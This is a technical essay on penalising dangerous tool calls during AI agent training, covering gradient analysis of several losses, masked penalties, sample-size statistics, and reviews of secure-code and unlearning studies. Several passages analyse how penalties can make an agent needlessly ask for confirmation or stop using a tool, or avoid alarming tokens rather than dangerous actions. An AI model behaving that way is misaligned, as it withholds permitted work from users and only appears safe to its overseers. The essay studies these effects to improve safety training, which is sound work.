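In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a useful set of shell commands. They tested a verifier that allows or blocks commands before execution, so their results don't show what training does to a model, but their data can help measure it. The set includes 170 harmless commands that contain alarming tokens, such as one that finds temporary files and passes them to `rm`. These come from NL2Bash, a public collection of Bash commands with English descriptions. Another 377 harmless commands contain no such tokens.

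A trainer could give the English descriptions to the control and the penalised model and check the commands they write. If the penalised model's accuracy falls further below the control's on the 170 than on the 377, it has probably learned to avoid alarming tokens rather than dangerous actions. The set doesn't cover `sudo` or `kill -9`, which also have many safe uses, because Liu and colleagues removed commands containing them. The descriptions also leave out most of the context needed to judge whether a deletion is safe on a particular machine.

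### How many trials are enough

Suppose a penalised agent completes 300 independent trials without a catastrophe. If its true catastrophe rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. In general, this bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials. If an agent at the 1% bound faced a thousand similar situations a day, it would cause about ten catastrophes daily. Showing that the rate is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 clean trials.

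The trials have to be independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each also gives 300 trials, but if every repeat of a task turned out the same way, the trainer would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be nearly 10%. Yang and colleagues face a similar problem when they estimate the uncertainty of their human checks, so they resample whole families instead of treating related judgements as independent.

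Measuring collateral suppression means comparing two success rates. Let $p_1$ be the control's rate, $p_2$ the penalised model's rate and $\bar p$ their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent tasks. For a fall from 95% to 90%, $n$ is about 435. AgentBoundary has enough authorised, risky-looking tasks for that. With the 45 tasks in OSGuard, the same test would reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 95% to about 74%.

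Finding no difference in a small test is weak evidence that there is none. If both models completed 95 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rate would run from about −6 to +6 percentage points.

Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. The trainer then uses McNemar's test to compare the number of tasks that only the control completed with the number that only the penalised model completed. If these are 6% and 1% of all tasks, the fall is still five points, but about 220 tasks are enough to detect it.

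Training the same model again with a different random seed can produce different behaviour, and adding more tasks doesn't remove this variation. The trainer should therefore repeat both the control and the penalised training several times. The refusal experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* used one seed, so it is unclear how much of the difference between its models would appear again in a second run.

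## How a penalty on the whole call reaches its harmless parts

A penalty on a whole call can cause collateral suppression in two ways. In the direct one, the loss includes the shared tokens, so training makes them less likely along with the decisive ones. A masked penalty prevents this by leaving the shared tokens out of the loss.

The penalty also reaches harmless parts indirectly, through the model's weights. The model uses the same weights in every context, so even with a mask, a training step that makes `data` less likely in one project changes its probability in others too.

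### How hard each loss pushes

The gradient of a loss with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as the logit rises. A training step moves the logit in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the gradient. Let $z$ be the logit of a penalised token and $p$ its probability. With softmax, $p$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$ as $z$ rises, which gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\bigl[-\log(1-p)\bigr] = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\log p = \frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p$$

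The loss on the left is unlikelihood. The one on the right is the simplest penalty, which minimises the log-probability of the bad token. A negative advantage in reinforcement learning has the same effect.

Suppose the harmless tool name `delete_path` has a probability of 0.98 at its position and the dangerous token `data` has a probability of 0.02 at its own. Unlikelihood pushes each token down with a strength equal to its probability, so it pushes the tool name 49 times harder than `data`. The log-probability penalty instead pushes `data` 49 times harder.

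The table shows the effect of repeated steps. For simplicity, each position is a choice between the penalised token and one alternative, and each step changes the two logits directly by 0.1 times their gradients.

| Steps | Tool name, unlikelihood | `data`, unlikelihood | Tool name, log-probability penalty | `data`, log-probability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
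| 25 | 0.48 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 250 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.70 | practically 0 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

Unlikelihood halves the probability of the tool name before it lowers that of `data` by a tenth. The log-probability penalty nearly eliminates `data` in 25 steps and hardly changes the probability of the tool name, so a trainer who stopped there would get the intended result. If training continues, the penalty keeps pushing `data` down, and it pushes the tool name down harder as the tool name becomes less likely. The tool name's probability takes about 260 steps to fall to 0.50 and then collapses within another 40.

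A retain term changes the outcome. Suppose that the trainer adds equally many safe calls with the same tool, in contexts that the model can't tell apart when it writes the tool name. The retain term pushes the tool name up with a strength of $1-p$. If the trainer gives the penalty a weight of $\lambda$, unlikelihood pushes it down with a strength of $\lambda p$, and the two balance at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

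With equal weights, the model ends up calling the tool half the time, and with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 91% of the time. The log-probability penalty pushes the tool name's probability down with a strength of $\lambda(1-p)$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, this is always weaker than the retain term's push, so the tool name keeps its high probability.

The probability that a penalised token loses also moves to other tokens. The log-probability penalty raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely token gains most. Penalising `data` raises the logit of `tmp` with a strength of 0.90 and that of `cache` with a strength of 0.08. After 25 steps of the same size, the probability of `cache` has fallen from 0.08 to about 0.01, although deleting `cache` is safe. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this a squeezing effect and attributes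 it to badly applied gradient ascent.

### How NPO scales the push

The gradient of negative preference optimisation is that of the log-probability penalty, multiplied by a factor:

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = w\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad w = \frac{2}{1 + \left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi(y \mid x)\right)^{\beta}}$$

The factor $w$ starts at 1, and $\beta$ determines how quickly it shrinks. Once the call is a thousand times less likely than under the reference, $w$ is 0.67 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 0.002 if $\beta$ is 1.

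NPO applies the same factor $w$ to every token of the call, so it pushes each token with a strength of $w(1-p)$. This slows the damage to the tool name but gives it no special protection. In the example above, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the tool name's probability would take more than 4,500 steps to fall to 0.50, instead of 260. The factor depends only on the probability of the whole call, which halves whether the model halves the probability of `data` or `delete_path`. A model can therefore reduce the NPO loss by becoming less likely to call the tool at all.

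### What cancels in a pair

The two log-probabilities that DPO compares are sums over tokens, and the calls that delete `tmp` and `data` are identical up to `/srv/app/`. Each shared token has the same context in both calls, so it also has the same log-probability. These terms cancel exactly when DPO subtracts one sum from the other, so DPO does not directly raise or lower the probability of the tool name, whatever that probability is.

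Where the calls diverge, most parts of the two gradients also cancel, leaving a push of +1 on the logit of `tmp`, −1 on the logit of `data` and 0 on the logit of `cache`. DPO multiplies these by $\beta$ and by a factor that starts at one half and shrinks as the gap widens. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first downward push on `data` is 0.05, however likely `data` is.

DPO's effects on the two calls' identical endings don't cancel. The closing quotation mark follows `tmp` in one call and `data` in the other, so the model computes its probability from different contexts. DPO pushes that probability up after `tmp` and down after `data`. The downward push is tiny while the probability is close to 1, but it grows as the probability falls, as it does for the tool name under the log-probability penalty.

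In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related problem. They trained models to extract facts from text as JSON records, using pairs in which the rejected record was valid but had, for example, one wrong label. They divided the tokens into those that decide whether a record is correct, the brackets, commas and quotation marks around them, and repeated text such as field names. In DPO and several of its variants, a visible part of the gradient fell on punctuation and repeated text. In plain DPO, any net gradient on those tokens has to come from after the point where the two outputs first differ, which in a long list of records can still be most of the text. They name tool arguments as a possible application but didn't test any.

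The prefix also cancels only if both responses call the same tool. If the chosen response is a refusal or a question to the user, the two texts diverge at the start, and DPO directly penalises opening a call. When the prefix does cancel, the chosen call can still become less likely, because DPO rewards a wider gap between the two calls' probabilities even if both fall (likelihood displacement).

Some preference losses divide each log-probability by the length of the response so that long responses aren't at a disadvantage. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen published in 2024, widens the gap

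$$\frac{1}{|y^{+}|}\log \pi(y^{+} \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^{-}|}\log \pi(y^{-} \mid x)$$

where $|y^{+}|$ and $|y^{-}|$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected calls. Every token of the shared prefix now has a weight of $1/|y^{+}| - 1/|y^{-}|$, which is zero only if the calls are equally long.

This matters most when a call is dangerous because it leaves something out. Suppose the safe call runs `purge-logs --all --dry-run` and has 24 tokens, while the dangerous one omits `--dry-run` and has 20. Each token in the shared prefix then has a weight of 1/24 − 1/20 = −1/120, so SimPO makes the tool name less likely. This weight is only a sixth the size of the 1/20 on each later token of the dangerous call, but a long prefix has many tokens, and training on many such pairs repeats the effect. If the dangerous call is longer, as when it adds `~/` to a list of folders, the weight is positive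 and SimPO makes the shared prefix more likely.

### How an update spreads to other contexts

In the last layer of the network, the indirect route follows from the way the model computes logits. Put the lists of numbers that belong to the tokens into a matrix $W$, one row for each token, so that a hidden state $h$ gives the logits $Wh$. Let $g$ be the list of gradients on those logits. For a log-probability penalty on `data`, it is 0.98 for `data`, −0.90 for `tmp` and −0.08 for `cache`. A training step of size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta\, g h^{\top}$ from $W$. In another context, with hidden state $h'$, the logits then change by

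$$\Delta z' = -\eta\, (h \cdot h')\, g$$

The other context gets the same pattern of pushes as the penalised context, scaled by the dot product $h \cdot h'$, which is large when the two hidden states are similar.

Suppose the user asks the agent to delete the contents of `data` in the project where that folder holds only replaceable test files. After `/srv/app/`, the model gives `data` a probability of 0.90 and `tmp` 0.08. Suppose also that $h \cdot h'$ is 80% of $h \cdot h$ throughout training. A penalty that lowers the logit of `data` relative to `tmp` by 5 in the first project then lowers it by 4 in this one. The odds of `data` over `tmp` fall from about 11:1 to about 1:5, so the agent now usually deletes the wrong folder. A masked penalty would do the same damage, because it still penalises the decisive token, which is what caused this change.

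This step barely changes the row of $W$ that belongs to `delete_path`, since $g$ is almost zero for every token except the three folder names. A masked penalty therefore affects the tool name less than a whole-call penalty does, at least through the last layer. But training also changes the earlier layers, and so changes the hidden states. Ren's more general analysis splits the influence of one training example on another into their similarity, a normalisation term and the gap between prediction and target. In the formula above, the dot product corresponds to the similarity and $g$ to the gap.

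A direct penalty on a shared token spreads in the same way. The hidden state just before the tool name is probably similar across most deletion requests, because the model is about to write the same word in each. Penalising the whole call for one dangerous deletion can therefore make the agent less likely to call the tool for harmless ones.

### Penalties on nearly correct answers

The best evidence on whether these effects matter in real training comes from mathematical reasoning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. For each question the model writes a group of answers, here eight. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by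 the standard deviation to get the advantage, which it applies to every token of the answer. It therefore penalises a wrong answer more heavily when fewer answers in the group are wrong. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has an advantage of −2.65.

Deng and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they made one GRPO update, measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed, and then reset the model. The update was meant to make correct answers more likely, but on some questions it barely did, and on others it made them less likely. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers by setting all negative advantages to zero, the gains on many of the worst-affected questions were several times as large, so the penalties had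 caused much of the problem.

The smallest gains came on questions where a wrong answer was almost right. One such answer went wrong only near the end, and another had the correct result in the wrong format. A tool call with one dangerous argument is also only partly wrong.

Their theorem explains this with the quantities derived above. Take a token $v$ in a correct answer, where the hidden state is $h'$ and the list of probabilities is $p'$, and a token $u$ in a wrong answer, with $h$ and $p$. Let $e_v$ and $e_u$ be lists with a 1 for that token and 0 everywhere else. The penalty on $u$ lowers the log-probability of $v$ in proportion to

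$$\underbrace{(e_v - p') \cdot (e_u - p)}_{\text{similarity of prediction errors}} \times \underbrace{(h' \cdot h)}_{\text{similarity of hidden states}}$$

The theorem adds this up over all pairs of tokens and subtracts the corresponding sum for how much correct answers raise one another's probability. When the total is large, the correct answer gains little probability or even loses some. To test this, Deng and colleagues ranked questions by the total and compared the ranking with the measured changes in probability. For one model with 47 usable questions, the ten with the highest totals included six of the ten with the smallest gains, while about two would be expected from a random ranking. For another model, with 57 questions, the overlap was five out of ten.

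The proof treats the hidden states as numbers that training can change freely, and it assumes that all answers begin with different tokens. Tool calls usually begin with the same tokens, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. But if every sampled answer starts with the same tokens, the direct effects on those tokens' probabilities cancel, because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

The pushes on the tool name don't cancel if only some of the attempts call the tool. Suppose that out of eight attempts, three delete `tmp`, one deletes `data` and four ask the user to confirm again. If the trainer scores everything except the deletion of `data` as 1, each correct call pushes the tool name up by 0.38 and the deletion of `data` pushes it down by 2.65, for a total of −1.51. The four needless questions get a total push of +1.51. The agent becomes less likely to use the tool, although three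 of its four calls were correct.

### Sparing some tokens of a wrong answer

Removing the penalties altogether isn't a good solution. Deng and colleagues trained a model without negative advantages, and it averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. Their method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), instead reduces the penalty on selected tokens.

NTHR scores each token of a wrong answer by summing the product above over all tokens of the correct answers. If the score is above a threshold based on the average influence that the correct answers have on one another, NTHR multiplies the token's penalty by a factor below 1. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30 and left 29 out of its final list. High-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belonged to correct steps.

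With the factor set to zero, single updates raised the probability of the correct answers more than ordinary GRPO did on every question in the test. Removing the penalty from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped only a little. In full training runs, Deng and colleagues used a factor of $2\,|0.5 - q|$, where $q$ is the share of correct answers in the group, so NTHR spared the selected tokens completely when half the answers were right. The averages over the five benchmarks were:

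| Model and training problems | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are all in the same direction but small. For the 3B model, one benchmark, AMC, contributed more than the entire net improvement, with accuracy rising from 35% to 47.5%. AMC scores change in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test has 40 questions and that the model answered only five more correctly.

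Reducing the penalty on selected tokens of the wrong answers helped, but when the researchers reduced it on every token, the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell to 40.0%, below ordinary GRPO. The size of the reduction also mattered, since a factor equal to $q$ lowered the model's average to 40.6% even when applied only to the selected tokens.

NTHR wouldn't necessarily protect a tool name from the start of training. If the tool name has a probability of 0.98 in both the safe and the dangerous call, and one alternative has the rest, the similarity of the prediction errors is only about 0.0008. If the probability falls to 0.50, the similarity rises to 0.5. The score would rise only once the model became less certain of the tool name. A mask based on decisive tokens would spare the tool name from the first step.

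A follow-up paper, *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025), scored the tokens of correct answers as well. Most scores were close to zero, and training only on the tokens with large scores worked about as well as training on all of them. Adjusting the training to make observed correct answers more likely improved the model's most likely answer, while the opposite adjustment improved its chance of solving a hard problem at least once in many attempts. An agent that deletes files usually gets only one attempt, so the first adjustment is more relevant to it.

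### Search agents that unlearn a good search

The same effect appears in models that call a tool. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on the final answer, and GRPO gave the same advantage to every token the model wrote, including the search queries. The search results stayed in the context but didn't count in the loss.

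Ordinary GRPO training collapsed within 300 steps in all four versions of the model tested. In the run described in most detail, the probability of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability declined steadily while the reward kept rising. The probability then dropped sharply and the gradients exploded. In single-update tests on models from steps 120 to 140, correct responses became less likely for more than half of the questions. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed before the collapse, so a trainer who watched only the reward and tool use would have had little warning.

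Many of the penalised responses contained a good tool call. The researchers counted the first search in a wrong response as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a search in a correct response. The share of wrong responses with a correct first search rose to about 60% by step 140. Meanwhile, the probability of the first search fell faster than that of the next step in the response.

Two responses tried to answer who won the 2015 grand final of the National Rugby League. The first searched for "NRL grand final 2015 winner" and the second for "who won nrl grand final 2015", and both found the article on the match. The first answered "North Queensland Cowboys", but the second answered "North Queensland", which was marked wrong. GRPO then penalised the second response's search along with its incomplete answer. The queries are worded differently, so the rewards and penalties on their tokens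 don't cancel as they would in an identical prefix. Because the queries appear in very similar contexts, the penalty on the second can also make the first less likely.

Two things complicate the comparison with dangerous calls. First, the search results contain text unlike the model's own, and Deng and colleagues found that each further round of search made the model's next words less probable. The factor $1-p$ gives low-probability tokens a strong push, so this probably made the collapse worse. Second, other researchers have blamed the same kind of collapse on differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them. An agent that makes one short deletion call has less text in which such problems can build up.

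Deng and colleagues stopped the collapse with an added loss, LLDS, that protects responses with an advantage of zero or more. It applies only when an update makes a step in such a response less likely overall, and it penalises the drop only on the tokens whose probability fell. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse from about training step 200 to about step 220, while a weight of 0.2 prevented it. Over seven question-answering benchmarks, the average share of exactly correct answers rose from 33.6% to 44.1% for the 3B instruction-tuned model and from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7B base model. The lower figures are for GRPO without LLDS, taken from the best checkpoints before the collapse.

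LLDS works like a retain term that applies only when a good call is losing probability. The experiment kept the penalties on good searches inside wrong responses, so it doesn't show how much masking those searches would have helped.

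## Penalties confined to the decisive tokens

A masked penalty can affect the probability of the shared tokens only indirectly, by changing the model's weights. Researchers have tried masked losses mainly on models that write code and models trained to forget facts.

### From a pair of calls to a masked loss

A trainer who has a dangerous call can proceed as follows:

1. Write a safe call for the same context. For the call that deletes `/srv/app/data`, this could be the call that deletes `/srv/app/tmp`.
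2. Compare the two calls token by token.
3. Build the mask, which has one number $m_t$ for each token of the dangerous call: 1 for a decisive token and 0 for a shared one. If the comparison marks nothing, because the dangerous call only leaves something out, put a 1 at the first token where it departs from the safe call.
4. Give the model the context and the whole dangerous call, and compute the penalty only on tokens with a 1.
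5. Mix these examples with ordinary good ones, which supply the retain term.

The masked versions of unlikelihood and of the log-probability penalty are

$$L_{\text{UL}}^{m} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log(1-p_t), \qquad L_{\text{LP}}^{m} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_t$$

The trainer multiplies one of the penalties by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the good examples. Tokens with a zero in the mask stay in the context, so the model still reads the request, the tool name and `/srv/app/` before it reaches `data`. The penalty therefore applies to `data` in that position and after that request.

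The loss on the safe call can be masked too. SafeCoder, He and colleagues' method for secure code, uses one masked loss to raise the probability of the changed tokens in the secure program and a masked unlikelihood loss on the changed tokens in the vulnerable one. Each training step draws a random example from a combined dataset and applies the ordinary loss if the example is an ordinary instruction with its answer, or the two masked losses if it is a pair of programs.

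He and colleagues used an ordinary dataset 5 or 12 times as large as the security dataset and did not adjust that ratio. But they duplicated examples of rare vulnerabilities until each combination of vulnerability type and programming language had at least 20 or 40. Across five random seeds, duplication raised the average security of the generated code and reduced the variation between runs. Rare errors in tool calls would probably need duplicating too, since a dataset might contain hundreds of wrong paths and only a few missing `WHERE` clauses.

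A mask is also useful without a penalty. If a recorded session contains a catastrophic deletion followed by a good recovery, the trainer can leave the deletion out of the ordinary loss and still teach the model the recovery. Ryan Wang and colleagues tested this idea on toxic text in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025). Their method, SLUNG, keeps risky tokens in the context but does not train the model to write them. The trained models became better at recognising toxic text without writing more of it. An agent similarly has to understand what `data` holds in order to leave it alone.

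### What one step does to the three folders

The table shows how one training step of size 1 changes the logits of the last path segment. In the last row, the trainer also raises the probability of `tmp`, as SafeCoder does for secure tokens.

| Loss | `tmp` | `cache` | `data` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Masked log-probability penalty on `data` | 0.959 | 0.038 | 0.003 |
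| Masked unlikelihood on `data` | 0.902 | 0.079 | 0.019 |
| Masked unlikelihood on `data`, likelihood on `tmp` | 0.916 | 0.067 | 0.017 |

The log-probability penalty nearly eliminates `data`, but through the squeezing effect it also takes more than half the probability of `cache`. When a small step penalises a token with probability $p_{\text{bad}}$, another token $j$ gains probability only if

$$p_j + p_{\text{bad}} > \sum_k p_k^2$$

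where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Here the sum is 0.817. The left side is 0.92 for `tmp`, which gains, and 0.10 for `cache`, which loses. If the three probabilities were 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, the sum would be 0.415 and both safe folders would gain.

Squeezing is therefore worst when the model strongly prefers one token and already rarely writes the bad one. Ren and Sutherland, who named the effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), reached the same conclusion. Both conditions would hold when a fairly careful agent is penalised for a rare catastrophic call.

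One step of the unlikelihood penalty barely changes the probabilities. Its gradient is the log-probability penalty's gradient multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, which is 1/49 for `data`. It therefore works more slowly, but it protects `cache` no better because it pushes the logits in the same direction. `data` would need about 140 steps to fall to 0.003, and by then `cache` would have fallen to about 0.036. Any penalty that depends only on the probability of `data` has the same problem.

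The signal is weaker still for rarer mistakes. If the model wrote `data` once in ten thousand attempts, unlikelihood would push it down with a strength of 0.0001. A trainer could increase $\lambda$, which is less risky with a mask because the tool name doesn't receive the penalty directly. However, the larger weight could push too hard in contexts where the model often writes the dangerous token. The trainer could instead look for contexts where the model is more likely to make the mistake, and train on those.

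In the last row of the table, about three quarters of the fall in `data` comes from the likelihood loss on `tmp`. This loss treats `tmp` as the only right answer, so it also makes `cache` less likely. To protect `cache`, the retain term has to include similar requests for which deleting `cache` is correct.

### Masks in secure code generation

Generating secure code is the closest problem to tool calls on which researchers have compared masks. A vulnerable program and its repaired version do the same job and share most of their text. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, built an early system for this, SVEN. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained two prefixes, short lists of numbers that the model receives ahead of the text. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. Each adds about 0.1% to the number of parameters.

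The training data were 803 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix, which He and Vechev checked by hand. On the changed tokens, an ordinary likelihood loss taught each prefix its own kind of code. A second loss contrasted the two prefixes. For a secure program it is

$$L_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \frac{p_t^{\text{sec}}}{p_t^{\text{sec}} + p_t^{\text{vul}}}$$

where $p_t^{\text{sec}}$ and $p_t^{\text{vul}}$ are the token's probabilities under the secure and the vulnerable prefix. For a vulnerable program, the two swap places. On the unchanged tokens, a third loss penalised any departure from the original model's probabilities. It measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. This gives the shared tokens a retain term of their own, whereas SafeCoder relies on separate examples.

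He and Vechev tried three masks, which marked the whole program, the changed lines, or only the changed characters. The character mask failed for many vulnerable programs because the fix had only added code. In one example, a web page displayed text from users without neutralising scripts in it, and the fix wrapped the text in an escaping function. No character of the vulnerable version had changed, so its mask was all zeros. SVEN therefore marks changed characters in secure programs and changed lines in vulnerable ones.

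In a test on CodeGen, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters, this combination gave the best control over security and the whole-program mask gave the worst. But the KL loss covers only unmasked tokens, so the whole-program version had no KL loss. Its poor result could come from the wider training signal, the missing KL loss, or both.

The secure prefix raised the model's share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, these were the shares that CodeGen solved:

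| CodeGen size | First attempt, original | First attempt, SVEN | Within 100 attempts, original | Within 100 attempts, SVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 6.7% | 6.0% | 18.6% | 19.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 14.0% | 11.7% | 41.6% | 41.0% |
| 6.1 billion | 18.6% | 16.9% | 52.2% | 50.9% |

He and Vechev describe the reductions as slight. For an agent that gets one attempt, the first two columns matter most, and there the 2.7-billion-parameter model lost about a sixth of its successes. But another model, InCoder, improved from 15.7% to 16.8%.

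He and Vechev also varied the weight of the contrastive loss, which applied only to changed tokens. Above a weight of 4, security stayed good but the model wrote far fewer working programs. Masking the loss evidently didn't confine the effect of training to the changed tokens.

SafeCoder changes the model's own weights, as someone training an agent probably would. In tests by He and colleagues on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, 89% to 93% of the programs were secure after SafeCoder training, compared with 59% to 70% after the same instruction tuning without the security data. All six models scored lower with SafeCoder on first attempts at HumanEval, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, but scores on a second programming benchmark, MBPP, did not drop consistently.

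For two of the models, they also removed one component at a time:

| Training | StarCoder-1B, secure | StarCoder-1B, HumanEval | Phi-2, secure | Phi-2, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 20.4% | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| SafeCoder without masks | 79.9% | 20.1% | 80.3% | 47.1% |
| SafeCoder without unlikelihood | 87.0% | 19.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 19.4% | 90.9% | 46.1% |

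The masks improved security by 12.2 and 10.6 points, but the versions without masks scored slightly higher on HumanEval. So this experiment supports using masks to make training more effective, but it gives no evidence that they prevent collateral suppression. The large ordinary dataset may have protected the shared tokens even without masks. HumanEval may also have failed to detect any damage, because its problems don't closely resemble the penalised programs. Since He and colleagues removed the masks from both losses at once, the security gain may come as much from the masked likelihood loss as from the masked penalty.

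Unlikelihood training also helped, by 5.1 and 11.9 points. But after ordinary tuning these models wrote vulnerable code in 30% to 37% of samples, so many vulnerable tokens must have been common enough for the penalty to push their probability down strongly. The penalty would have almost no effect on a destructive path that an agent writes once in ten thousand calls.

SafeCoder's training also transferred poorly to new kinds of mistake. On vulnerability types missing from the training data, Mistral-7B's share of secure programs rose from 57.7% to 67.4%, CodeLlama-7B's and Phi-2's hardly changed, and StarCoder-1B's fell from 61.4% to 57.4%. SVEN did somewhat better, rising from 49.1% to 57.3% on 13 types it hadn't seen. Penalising `data` and `~/` may therefore not teach an agent to avoid omitting a `WHERE` clause.

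These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and their security rates are out of date. The differences between training methods on the same model are more likely to apply to current models, which still learn from losses on individual tokens. In both studies, the security rate also excluded programs that didn't parse or compile. A trainer who did the same with tool calls would miss malformed calls, one of the main forms of collateral suppression.

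### Rewarding secure tokens and penalising whole programs

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, tested SafeCoder on newer models, with less encouraging results. They used CodeLMSec, a benchmark that checks only security, and CWEval, which counts a program only if it is secure and also works. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, SafeCoder training raised the CodeLMSec score from 75.9% to 87.2%, but the CWEval score fell from 28.9% to 19.2% on C and C++ tasks and from 45.0% to 43.5% on Python. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct's scores also fell on both sets of CWEval tasks.

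Collateral suppression would look like this if it appeared in the security-sensitive tasks themselves. An agent might similarly avoid dangerous deletions but fail more of the safe ones. However, nearly all the C and C++ scores are multiples of 1/52, which suggests a test of 52 tasks, so the Qwen model lost only about five. Quan and colleagues were also comparing SafeCoder with a method of their own, and they applied SafeCoder to models that were already instruction-tuned, a case that He and colleagues said it doesn't address. There was no control that got the same extra training without the penalty, so the drop in score could come from the fine-tuning data.

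SRCode first trains a model to find and repair vulnerabilities, then uses reinforcement learning to train it to write programs. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a security measure. Each marked token earns a fixed reward of 0.2. If the program still contains a vulnerability, SRCode divides a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws equally among all the program's tokens.

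The reward is therefore local, while the penalty covers every token. Quan and colleagues argue that a vulnerability rarely comes from one bad token. It usually comes from missing logic, an inadequate check or a mishandled resource, and a missing check has no corresponding token to penalise. They also expect penalising single tokens to make the gradients noisy.

SRCode raised the Qwen model's CWEval score on C and C++ from 28.9% to 38.5%. When Quan and colleagues removed the token-level reward mechanism and kept the rest of the reinforcement learning, it reached only 30.8%:

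| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Working and secure (CWEval, C/C++) | Secure (CodeLMSec) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% |
| First stage only | 32.7% | 85.9% |
| Both stages, ordinary rewards | 30.8% | 83.9% |
| Both stages, token-level rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% |

On general programming tests, SRCode matched or slightly outperformed the original model. No version had a masked penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that a penalty on the whole program works better than a masked one. The removed mechanism appears to include both the local reward and the spread-out penalty, so the improvement may come mainly from the reward.

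A reward on a token is also less local than a mask on a loss. The reinforcement learning method that SRCode uses gives each token credit for some of the rewards that come after it, so a reward for a bounds check also makes the tokens leading up to the check more likely. In a tool call, a reward for `tmp` would similarly make the preceding `delete_path` more likely. This could offset some of the damage from a whole-call penalty, or encourage unnecessary deletions.

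The objection about missing logic is weaker for a query that lacks its `WHERE` clause, because a mask can mark the closing quote that ends the query too early. But the objection holds if the agent should have asked for confirmation first. In that case, rewarding the agent for asking probably gives a clearer signal than penalising any part of the later call.

### Forgetting an answer without forgetting the sentence

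Machine unlearning tests more directly whether masks protect nearby abilities. Many studies use TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. A model learns all the answers, then has to forget those about 20 of the authors. In the answer "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired", only the last two words contain the fact. The model still needs this kind of sentence to answer questions about the other authors, much as an agent still needs the name of its deletion tool.

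Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, had labels for the tokens that state each fact, so they could test a nearly ideal mask. They combined it with the log-probability penalty and with a saturated penalty, which for each token is

$$\ell = p^{\beta} \log p$$

The saturated penalty weakens as the token becomes unlikely. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored answers to the original questions and to rephrased versions. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

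| Tokens penalised | Penalty | Forgetting | Loss on the other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | saturated | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Labelled facts | log-probability | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| Labelled facts | saturated | 90.2% | 3.9% |

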